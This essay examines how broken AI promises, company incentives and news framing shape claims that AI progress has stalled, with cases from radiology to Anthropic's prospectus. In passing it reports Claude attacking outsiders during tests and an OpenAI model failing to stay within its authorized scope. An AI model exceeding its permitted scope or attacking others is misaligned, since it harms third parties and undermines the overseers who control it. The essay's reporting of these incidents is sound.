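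Researchers and companies keep making promises because promises bring in resources. In the 1990s the sociologist Harro van Lente described how a promise turns into a requirement. Researchers say a technology will be able to do something, funders pay for the work on that basis, and the researchers then have to deliver it. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that vague promises survive disappointment better than narrow ones because their promoters can revise what they meant. He thinks promises of AGI last especially long because they concern an undefined future, so nobody can check them now. If he is right, the broken promises people remember come mostly from optimists whose claims were specific enough to be proved wrong.

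### Why a missed deadline doesn't show a stall

The faulty inference has three steps:

1. Someone promised a capability by a certain date.
2. The capability did not arrive.
3. Therefore progress has stalled.

Suppose AI improves by 15 points a year on some scale, and an executive promises a gain of 30 points next year. If AI gains 15 points again, it falls 15 points short of the promise but has improved as fast as before. A shortfall shows a stall only if it is as large as the promised gain, which would mean AI had not improved at all.

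A missed promise can still be some evidence that AI progress has stalled, but how much depends on who made it. Suppose a reader thinks a stall has a 10 percent chance, and that any promise would fail if one happened. A careful forecaster might miss 20 percent of the time even when progress continues, so a miss should raise the reader's estimate to 36 percent. If a boastful executive misses 80 percent of the time even when progress continues, a miss should raise it only to 12 percent. People who already think AI executives exaggerate should therefore learn the least about AI progress from those executives' broken promises.

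Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?*, from late 2020, moves from AI's past disappointments to a guess that machines will never equal human intelligence, which its author admits is also his hope. Besides more recent disappointments, he describes a 1984 article he edited, in which the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth predicted that AI would soon replace experts in law, medicine and finance. Hayes-Roth conceded in 1998 that it had not. Decades of missed predictions show that people underestimated the problem, but they don't show that it is unsolvable.

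The same article quotes a better argument from Gary Marcus, who warned that a new AI winter might begin if governments and investors realized they had been "sold an unrealistic picture". This is a prediction about how funders will react, so it needs evidence that they are withdrawing.

### Radiologists

At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though The New Republic quotes him as adding, "It might be 10 years". The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that neither Richard Sutton nor Yoshua Bengio objected on stage, and that he found the argument compelling himself. Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would read the images, which was within Hinton's expertise, from his advice to stop training radiologists, which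 also depended on how hospitals work.

Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent in ten years, and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025.

The prediction about images held up better in tests than in hospitals. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But the accuracy of such tools can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals, and most detect only one condition in one type of scan. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that no physician has reviewed.

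Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, it took up 36 percent of radiologists' time. One reader of the Works in Progress article objected that the study included time spent on meals and on procedures that many radiologists never perform, so the share is probably higher for a typical radiologist. Even so, radiologists would have other work to do if a machine read every scan perfectly.

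The number of radiologists depends on insurance, law and demand for scans as well as on what AI can do. Someone who judged AI by that number would have seen no progress between 2016 and 2026, when developers went from building image classifiers to building systems that write software.

### Driverless cars

*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) calls self-driving perhaps the most overhyped use of AI. In 2015 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, described it as almost a solved problem. In 2017 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said the industry could achieve it "right now". In April 2019 Musk predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but Tesla had none in service by the end of that year. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

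Three articles published within 17 days in October 2022 wrote off self-driving cars. Chafkin (2022), in *Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere*, wrote that the industry had made little progress despite $100 billion of investment. Oreskovic (2022), in *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars*, used the language of the AI winters. Etherington (2022), in *It’s time to admit self-driving cars aren’t going to happen*, said that he had once been very optimistic. They had more evidence than Musk's record. The day before Etherington's article was published, Argo AI, a self-driving company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, announced that it was closing.

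By September 2026, Waymo was open to the public in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). That month its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, so the business may be in worse shape than the technology.

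Chafkin's headline looks less accurate now than when it was published. Etherington's is harder to judge because he specified that he meant driverless cars would not be everywhere within his readers' lifetimes, and 14 cities is far from everywhere. In 2024, Thais still put safe and reliable driverless cars "beyond the immediate horizon". She was right about the executives' exaggerations, but she relied on a 2019 source for the state of the technology.

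### Ninety percent of the code

Dario Amodei made his best-known short-term forecast on March 10, 2025. He expected that "in three to six months" AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). In twelve months, he said, AI "may" be writing essentially all of it, though programmers would still decide what to build and how it should fit together. He did not say whose code he meant, but Fortune (2025) reported the forecast as 90 percent of "all the code produced".

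The score depends heavily on what counts as "the code":

| Code counted | AI's share | Date of the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions by US developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site | About 29% | End of 2024 | *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), as dated by the Complexity Science Hub |
| All production code | 20–25% | September 2025 | Estimate by Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, in The Information |
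| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase | About 50% | October 2025 | Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% | October 2025 | Redwood Research |
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase | Over 80% | May 2026 | Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* |

The forecast was far off for the world's code. The Information's reporters asked Claude to grade it, and Claude gave it an F, although a chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence for the exact share. The forecast was also wrong at the deadline for Anthropic's merged code. It may have been right for all the code that Anthropic's staff found useful, but few listeners would have understood it that way.

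Amodei worsened the dispute over his prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code. In an interview with Salesforce head Marc Benioff, he called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether the model wrote 90 percent of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it did on many teams, but "not uniformly". Redwood Research worried less about the aggressive forecast than about his failure to admit clearly that it was wrong. Anthropic's figures stayed inconsistent afterward. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the head of Anthropic's coding product put the share of the company's code written by AI at "pretty much 100%", while a spokesperson put it at 70 to 90 percent.

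Redwood Research interpreted Amodei's forecast as a roughly 65 percent chance of success within six months. A forecaster with perfectly accurate odds would still be wrong on about a third of such predictions. Redwood also feared that criticism like its own would discourage executives from making predictions that people could check.

Amodei's forecast had failed by September 2025. But Anthropic reports that Claude's share of the company's merged code rose from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025 to about half by October and over 80 percent by the following May. These figures count lines of code, which Anthropic concedes overstate productivity. They still show that the use of AI for coding was growing rapidly while the forecast was failing.

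### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI set no numerical target in its promises about GPT-5. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a 2024 talk at Stanford that GPT-5 would be a lot smarter than GPT-4. When OpenAI released the model on August 7, 2025, he compared using it to talking with a PhD-level expert in any subject. The night before, he had posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from *Star Wars*. Many people expected a leap as obvious as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

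Part of the disappointment with GPT-5 had little to do with its abilities. On the first day, the software that chose between quick answers and longer reasoning malfunctioned, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem much less capable. OpenAI also withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, whose manner many users preferred, and restored it for paying customers after users protested. Landymore reports that GPT-5 made only marginal benchmark gains over its predecessor and that its launch revived fears that AI progress was stalling.

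Altman kept his literal promise, since GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4. But he had also implied that launch day would bring a dramatic leap. It did not, because OpenAI had already released reasoning models such as o1 and o3 between the two, and people who had used those saw a smaller step.

Landymore writes that some faith in the industry returned about three months later, when Google launched Gemini 3 in November, and that people began to doubt whether OpenAI could still lead it. One company's disappointing product had looked like a limit on the whole field.

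### The Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, called this a serious misrepresentation. He had listed the problems as open because he didn't know of any published solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. Weil deleted the post, and researchers at rival companies mocked OpenAI.

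The critics were right that GPT-5 had not solved the problems. It had searched the literature and found papers that a specialist had missed, which is useful. Someone might reasonably have concluded that AI was nowhere near solving the problems.

Less than three months later, in January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system that writes and checks formal proofs, produced a solution to Erdős problem 728. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had done this more or less autonomously. Models solved several more Erdős problems that year. Tao cautioned that the models were mostly solving the easier problems and that people seldom reported failed attempts, so a list of successes made the tools look more reliable than they were.

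The skeptics had checked the evidence, and they were right about what one model had done by October. But to predict what new models would do by January, they would have needed to know how quickly AI was improving at mathematics, and they could learn almost nothing about that from Weil's mistake.

### False alarms and lost trust

Experiments on weather warnings give some idea of how failed predictions affect trust. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice whose false alarm rate varied between groups. Very high and very low rates both led to worse decisions, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast included the probability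 of a freeze.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on AI promises. The participants in this experiment heard repeatedly from one adviser and soon learned whether the advice had been right, while the public hears from many AI companies and often can't tell whether one has kept its word. People can also ignore an adviser without believing the opposite. Someone who stops trusting AI executives can look at independent tests instead of assuming a stall.

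### Late but right in direction

Optimists often reply that they were right about the direction but wrong about the timing. Hinton told *The New York Times* in May 2025 that this was true of his 2016 prediction that AI would replace radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He said he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis, and he now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together.

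The reply works well for driverless cars and for Anthropic's code, where the promised capability arrived late or was nearly achieved. It works only partly for Hinton, because although AI did get better at reading scans, he had told people to stop training radiologists, and hospitals needed more of them.

These cases also make optimists look less accurate than they are, because a list of broken promises leaves out the predictions that came true. By his own account in his March 2025 talk, Amodei predicted around 2019 that within five years language models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code, and both happened. In the same talk, he said he was only 70 or 80 percent confident in his larger forecast, that models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years, and he acknowledged that progress might stop within months.

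An optimist who excuses every late arrival this way is making a forecast without a date, which is no easier to refute than an undated forecast of an AI winter. The reply is useful only with an estimate of how late the promises usually are. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code within six months, and fourteen months later Anthropic could confirm only that AI wrote more than 80 percent of its merged code. People make decisions based on these dates. The physician who wrote The New Republic's article knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of predictions that radiology would end.

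## Why AI companies both exaggerate and understate progress

The executives who made these promises have at other times asked people to expect less. An AI company has to persuade investors, customers, job candidates, rivals, regulators and the public, and a claim that impresses one audience may alarm another. Critics who assume that companies always exaggerate progress are therefore only partly right.

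### What each audience rewards

Companies gain most from claims of rapid progress when they need money. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at the rate of its sales in the first half of 2026. Anthropic owes the money even if business goes badly, so its investors need to believe that much better models are coming. But buyers of shares can sue a company that misled them, so it also has a reason to warn them about anything that might go wrong.

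Customers also pay for new models. In one recent quarter, Anthropic earned more than 80 percent of its revenue from models less than six months old. Overselling a new model is risky, though, because a disappointed buyer can switch to a competitor. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that two customers without long-term contracts provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Claims meant for the public can bring in business customers too. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's description of individual users as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people try Claude on their own and then persuade their employers to buy it.

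Recruits may want to work on the most capable models, but some choose an employer for its caution, and boasting about speed can drive them away. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to the website The State of AI. He resigned on September 8, writing that AI companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "playing with our lives", as Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports in Swedish.

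A company that is visibly ahead of its rivals attracts partners and staff, but publishing the evidence for its lead may help rivals catch up. Naam reports that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Publishing that evidence might have impressed investors, but it could also have shown competitors what worked.

Companies cite rapid progress to regulators when they want urgent rules or limits on chip exports to China, but after an accident they have reason to play down what their systems did. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, about a letter to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic said Claude's attacks on outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of tests, rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic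 later retreated from that position.

| Audience | Claiming more progress pays when | Claiming less pays when |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | The company needs money for computing power | Buyers of shares could sue over an exaggeration |
| Customers | They are choosing between new models | The product may disappoint, and they can switch |
| Recruits | They want to work at the frontier | They fear reckless development |
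| Rivals | A visible lead attracts partners and staff | Details would help competitors catch up |
| Regulators | The company wants urgent rules or export limits | It wants to avoid restrictions after an accident |
| The public | It wants users and attention | Expectations or fears have risen too far |

A company may also make a convenient claim because it is true. The table can explain why a company publicized a claim, but outsiders still have to check whether it was accurate.

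### Altman and Zuckerberg

In November 2024, after reports that OpenAI's next model had disappointed, Sam Altman posted "there is no wall". He gave no date or measure, so his claim was as vague as most of the forecasts of a stall he was answering. It held up better, because OpenAI announced o3 the following month and the best models kept improving. But readers couldn't check his claim against the unpublished results he could see when he wrote the post.

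In early January 2025, Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI". About two weeks later, he complained that hype on Twitter was out of control. He wrote that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not release it the next month, and asked people to "chill and cut your expectations 100x". The two statements were consistent, since OpenAI could know how to build AGI without having built it, but he had helped raise the expectations he was asking people to cut. Lower expectations also suited OpenAI, because customers waiting for AGI would find almost any real product disappointing, as many did when GPT-5 came out that August.

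In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's staff that AI agents had advanced more slowly than he had expected. The remark is more credible than a similar one to journalists would be, because employees who work on agents can tell when he is wrong about them. But an executive whose projects are late has a reason to blame the technology. Either way, Zuckerberg did not say that agents had stopped improving.

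### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI's September 2026 claim that GPT-6 Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" caused a more technical dispute. A model saturates a test when it scores so close to the maximum that the test can no longer measure improvement. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to François Chollet's visual puzzles, requires a system to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments by acting in them. People can solve all of the environments.

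The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, published two scores for Astra on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test, and 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own context-management features. A long series of moves can produce more text than a model can handle at once, so context management determines which parts to keep, shorten or discard.

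OpenAI can reasonably argue that it built these features as well as the model, and that a fair test of a system should include all its parts. ARC Prize uses the standard score to compare models from different companies, because otherwise a difference between two scores might come from the surrounding software. Astra fell 37.3 points short of a perfect score on the standard harness and 0.1 point short with OpenAI's additions, so it saturated the test only with those additions. The Next Web made this distinction in the title of its article, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and ARC Prize said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

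The best score was about 0.5 percent when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30 percent in July, and Astra roughly doubled that even on the lower of its two scores. The dispute therefore doesn't support claims of a stall, but someone who heard only that OpenAI had chosen the higher score might still conclude that most of the progress wasn't real.

### Anthropic's prospectus

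On June 1, 2026, Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, the document US law requires a company to file before it first sells shares to the public. It published a version on October 26 and listed on the Nasdaq in November. Investing News Network (2026) calls the initial public offering the largest on record.

Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, or about 28 percent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns AI Could Pose 'Existential Risks to Humanity'* reports that they took up 38 of 277 pages in SpaceX's prospectus, or about 14 percent. Some of Anthropic's risks are routine, such as losing key staff or facing lawsuits. Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a great many risks.

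Anthropic has warned both that it might lose its lead and that AI might improve too fast. According to Yeni Şafak, it says that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and that the differences between leading companies' models may narrow. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports its warning that AI's contribution to its research could carry progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". None of these warnings describes a technical limit on the whole field, although a stall would threaten a company that depends on selling new models.

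Anthropic's plans for growth depend on continued progress. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. It also presents self-improvement to the same investors as a danger. CBS News reports its warning that a model might pass on flaws to its successors that people would struggle to detect or repair.

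### Leading 26 percent of the research

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. It also reported no sustained doubling of its development speed. Both findings can be true, because Claude could "lead" a quarter of the work without making all of it much faster.

Suppose that research consists of tasks done one after another, that Claude leads a share p of them by working time, and that it does those tasks s times as fast as people would. The whole project then speeds up by

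speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.26 and s = 5, research goes about 1.26 times as fast. Even if Claude finished its share instantly, the speedup would be only about 1.35, because people would still need as long as before for the other 74 percent. To double the overall speed even then, people would have to do their share about 1.5 times as fast.

Real research is less orderly than this. Claude can also help with tasks that people lead, which would raise the total, but an experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week takes a week regardless of who designed it. Claude's share of the work may also differ from its share of the time, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each task. Claude did this work under human supervision, so the 26 percent doesn't mean a quarter of the research ran without people.

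Anthropic could therefore have handed over research to Claude very quickly between February and August without coming close to doubling the pace of research. The 26 percent figure supports Anthropic's business plan and suits investors who hope that AI will soon build its own successors. It is less welcome to people who fear that outcome, and Calvin listed it among his reasons to doubt the company's commitment to safety. Regulators have more reason to be reassured that the pace hasn't doubled, because this suggests that the runaway feedback they worry about hasn't begun. Naam writes that Anthropic expects the pace to double soon, which is why he calls its removal of METR's evidence irresponsible.

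Someone could quote Anthropic accurately to argue for a stall, by citing only the missing doubling, or for an explosion, by citing only the 26 percent.

### Danger warnings as advertising

AI companies also say their products could be catastrophically dangerous. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Many critics consider such warnings a kind of advertising, because they imply that the products are powerful.

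Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that Anthropic researchers' public warnings had shocked her. But she said some of this might be marketing, since Anthropic and OpenAI were approaching stock-market listings, Dagens PS reports. The State of AI calls extinction an "unusually cheap thing" for Anthropic to discuss, because it made the company look more responsible than its competitors. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that such talk might attract money because investors who believe they are protecting humanity's future can treat an extreme financial gamble as an ethical duty.

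Some people who dismiss the warnings have their own interests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the laboratories' fears a "distraction". Nvidia sells chips to those laboratories and would lose orders if they slowed down. President Trump called the concerns a hoax, and Chinese state media described Anthropic's call for restraint as a response to Chinese competition.

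Anthropic's prospectus warned that advanced AI poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and newspapers put the phrase in headlines. But thezvi, who examined the document closely, thinks the company mentioned extinction only briefly and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, because it wanted to sound like a normal business. If he is right, Anthropic expected extinction warnings to worry investors, not to help sell shares. It also told investors that it believed "the market will reward" trustworthy AI, so it evidently hoped to profit from a reputation for safety.

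In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Missing a release is expensive if OpenAI depends on new models as heavily as Anthropic does. Altman also ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026, telling Fortune that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" because of safety concerns.

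Critics can find a commercial reason for each decision. A model that attacked a customer's systems could bring lawsuits and new restrictions, so even a company that cared only about profit might hold it back. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic before listing its own shares. By late October, thezvi expected OpenAI to release a successor, 6.2 Astra, so the company may have lost a few months of sales rather than a whole generation of models.

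However, a company that withholds a model to avoid lawsuits must believe the model could do harm. OpenAI would then have acted out of self-interest, but the danger would still be real. The charge that warnings are only advertising is true only if executives don't believe them.

Anthropic's record is mixed. In reply to Calvin, Amodei listed costly choices, including delaying a model called Mythos, filtering requests about biology very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He also cited Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which began when the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump responded in February 2026 by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Amodei acknowledged that people could suspect an ulterior motive behind each choice. thezvi agrees that the choices were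 expensive but thinks other considerations forced some of them. The Pentagon dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for a principle, though that principle had little to do with extinction.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* makes the best case against Anthropic. In 2023, when investors valued the company at about $4 billion, it promised to pause development if its models became too capable for its safety measures. It dropped that promise in February 2026, the same month it raised money at a valuation of $380 billion. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, explained that a pause by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches accepts this logic but objects that competition removed the promise. It doesn't claim that the higher valuation caused the change.

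Anthropic's actions later in the year don't clearly support either side. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for slower development, and explained that he was concerned about future models that could fully automate AI research. At the end of November, it postponed training its next models. It had already listed its shares, so the delay can't have been a way to sell the new ones. Világgazdaság suggests that shareholders might benefit anyway, because most of Anthropic's spending on computing earns no direct revenue.

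Employees can be easier to judge than companies. NDTV reported that Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, so he gave them up. He may have gained attention by resigning publicly, but he had no reason to advertise a company he was leaving.

### How outsiders discount company evidence

AI companies' claims about progress are hard to correct for because the companies don't always exaggerate. An admission of weakness is more credible when it hurts the company making it, but outsiders often can't tell which statements do. An admission that agents are slow may calm regulators, and a warning that AI is improving too fast may attract investors.

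Evidence against a stall is easy to dismiss when it comes from AI companies, because they would probably announce impressive progress either way. Suppose someone thinks progress and a stall are equally likely. Suppose also that a company would announce impressive progress 95 percent of the time if progress continued and 90 percent of the time if it had stalled. An announcement should then raise the person's estimate that progress is continuing only from 50 to about 51 percent. A good result on an independent test would raise it to about 82 percent if the test gave such results 90 percent of the time under progress and 20 percent of the time under a stall.

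The two kinds of evidence deserve different levels of trust, even though they concern the same company. ARC Prize produced both of Astra's scores itself, and even the lower one shows a large gain since March. Outsiders can also test a released model, but they rely on Anthropic for most of what they know about its internal research.

People can still use a company's figures if they allow for errors in both directions. Suppose a company reports a gain of 14 points on a capability index, and a reader suspects it may have overstated or understated the gain by up to 5 points. The true gain would then be between 9 and 19 points. The reader should be unsure how fast AI is improving, but to believe that progress had stopped, they would have to suspect the company of exaggerating by nearly 14 points.

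## Why news media report that AI has hit a wall

Most people learn about AI progress from journalists, not from prospectuses or benchmark tables, and journalists can cover only a few of the many developments. For them, a report that AI has hit a wall has advantages over a report that it has improved again. It fits in one sentence, while an accurate account of lower returns from one training method takes several paragraphs. It also lets them quote well-known people who disagree, such as Gary Marcus, who predicted a wall, and Sam Altman, who denied there was one.

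It also contradicts what readers have been hearing. For example, The Information opened its November 2024 article about Orion, OpenAI's next model, by reporting that the number of people using ChatGPT and similar products was soaring, but the models behind them seemed to be improving more slowly.

### Bad news and surprising news

Stories that AI has stalled could appeal to readers because they are bad news or because they are surprising. Once everyone had come to expect a stall, outlets would keep publishing these stories if readers mainly wanted bad news, but would switch to stories of unexpected progress if readers wanted surprises.

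Information theory measures how surprising an event is from its probability p:

surprise = −log₂ p

Suppose readers are 90 percent sure that the next major model will be clearly better than the last. News that it is clearly better would carry 0.15 bits of surprise, while news that it isn't would carry 3.3 bits, about 22 times as much. If readers were 90 percent sure that it would not be clearly better, the two figures would swap.

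AI progress has been so steady that it gives journalists few surprises to report. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* describes gains on METR's measure of task length as "startlingly regular". The length doubled eight times, from about 4 minutes to 17 hours, before METR's tasks became too easy to measure it reliably. The eighth doubling added more time than the first seven combined, but a journalist who had covered those seven would have had little new to write about the eighth.

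A preference for bad news gives editors no particular reason to choose stories about a stall. A stall would hurt people who own shares in AI companies, but it would relieve people who fear losing their jobs to AI. Rapid progress also produces plenty of bad news, including fraud and cyberattacks.

Selecting surprising stories can mislead readers even if every story is accurate. Suppose companies release 20 models in a year and one disappoints. If journalists cover that one and only two of the others, a third of their stories will be about a disappointment, although only 5 percent of the models disappointed.

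### The Upworthy headline tests

Upworthy, a website that presented itself as a source of positive news, tested its headlines by randomly showing visitors different versions for the same story. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) used these tests to find out whether negative words attract readers. The data covered 22,743 experiments from January 2013 to April 2015, with about 105,000 headline variations shown more than 370 million times. Removing the experiments with only one headline, most of which compared pictures, left 12,448.

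They used a standard word list to count positive and negative words. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39 percent, so one more negative word would raise the rate to about 1.42 percent, or about three extra clicks for every 10,000 times Upworthy showed the headline.

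Random assignment rules out differences between stories or visitors as the cause, but not other differences between headlines. Editors who added a negative word may also have made the headline more vivid. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and complexity, but other features can matter far more than one word. In one test of four headlines for a story about cannabis, click rates ranged from 0.58 to 0.94 percent, so the best headline's rate was about 60 percent higher than the worst's.

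The result may not carry over to news about AI. The researchers sorted the stories into topics such as entertainment, parenting, and government and the economy, none of which was technology. The effect was strongest for government and the economy, which is probably the closest to AI news. The kind of negative word also mattered. Words associated with sadness raised the click rate, those associated with fear lowered it, and those associated with anger had no clear effect. It is unclear which of these emotions, if any, a word like "plateau" would arouse.

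Upworthy tested different headlines for the same story. Its experiments suggest that an editor with a story about Orion could gain a few clicks from a gloomier headline, but they can't show whether readers would rather read about a stall than a breakthrough. Clicks also matter less to The Information, which sells subscriptions, than to free websites that summarize its articles.

### How the Orion story spread

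The Information's article *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* described slower improvement in large language models, which it called the "basic building blocks" of AI products. It also reported that OpenAI was developing new techniques to make up for the slowdown and that Google was making changes after similar difficulties. Both points appeared in the opening paragraphs, which people can read without a subscription.

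On November 9, TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024) repeated the most important qualification, that employees who tested Orion had found it better than OpenAI's existing models. The gain was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Orion might not be reliably better in some areas, such as coding.

Three days later, Dataconomy's *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* (2024) reported that Orion had matched GPT-4 after only 20 percent of its training. An editor could have presented this as rapid progress. Dataconomy acknowledged that it might sound impressive, but reasoned that Orion might not beat GPT-4 by much because models improve most early in training.

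Other outlets went further. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* has a cautious headline, but its first sentence says that language models seem "to have hit a ceiling". By November 28, eWeek's *OpenAI Orion Model Evaluation Setbacks Spark Industry Concerns* (2024) was calling the gains "minimal" compared with the earlier jump.

| Earlier account | Later account |
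|---|---|
| The rate of improvement in language models "appears to be slowing down" (The Information) | Their development "seems to have hit a ceiling" (The Decoder) |
| Orion outperforms existing models, but by less than GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3 (TechCrunch) | Orion "barely outperforms GPT-4" (The Decoder) |
| Google has faced "similar challenges" (The Information) | The slowdown "affects the entire AI industry" (The Decoder) |

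The Information's own journalists also shortened the claim. Their first headline limited the slowdown to GPT models, but a follow-up was titled *Following OpenAI, Google Changes Tack to Overcome AI Slowdown*.

Bloomberg and Reuters gave the broader claim some support that month with their own reports about the limits of scaling at OpenAI and its competitors. But the articles by TechCrunch, Dataconomy, The Decoder and eWeek all relied on The Information, so a reader who saw all four had only one piece of evidence about Orion.

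Marketing AI Institute reported that some OpenAI employees disputed that scaling was slowing down. It quoted a November 10 post pointing out that developers could now scale test-time compute, as in o1, as well as training. OpenAI's staff had an obvious interest in saying so, but the distinction was correct and important for readers to know.

Language models kept improving after news reports said they had hit a ceiling near GPT-4's level. One Useful Thing counts 180 models that are now better than GPT-4 was at its release, including 19 that can run on a modern smartphone.

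The story could change in this way without any of these journalists wanting AI progress to stall. A writer with two minutes of a reader's attention will often leave out qualifications, for example by shortening "the current method of training language models" to "language models".

### Two Stanford reports

Writers who are optimistic about AI drop qualifications too. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, quotes the AI Index of April 2026 as concluding that AI capability "is not plateauing". It reports that AI now solves nearly 100 percent of software engineering problems and has become "consistently reliable". Qazinform's *AI is advancing faster than expected* puts that result at nearly 100 percent of the human baseline, which is a different claim because people don't solve every problem. Qazinform also reports that AI agents still failed about one in three real computer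 tasks.

Stanford's own account was more careful. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, wrote that AI's capabilities were advancing quickly but that people's ability to measure and manage them was not keeping up. The report's capabilities chapter, *Technical Performance* (Stanford HAI, 2026), describes rapid improvement across language, reasoning, coding and mathematics, but warns of growing doubts about benchmarks' reliability.

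An editor could have drawn a gloomier story from the same report, but a headline about a general stall would have been wrong. Lynch notes that robots succeeded in only 12 percent of real household tasks, and that AI still had trouble telling the time and planning in several steps. But agents' success on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, had risen from 20 percent in 2025 to 77.3 percent.

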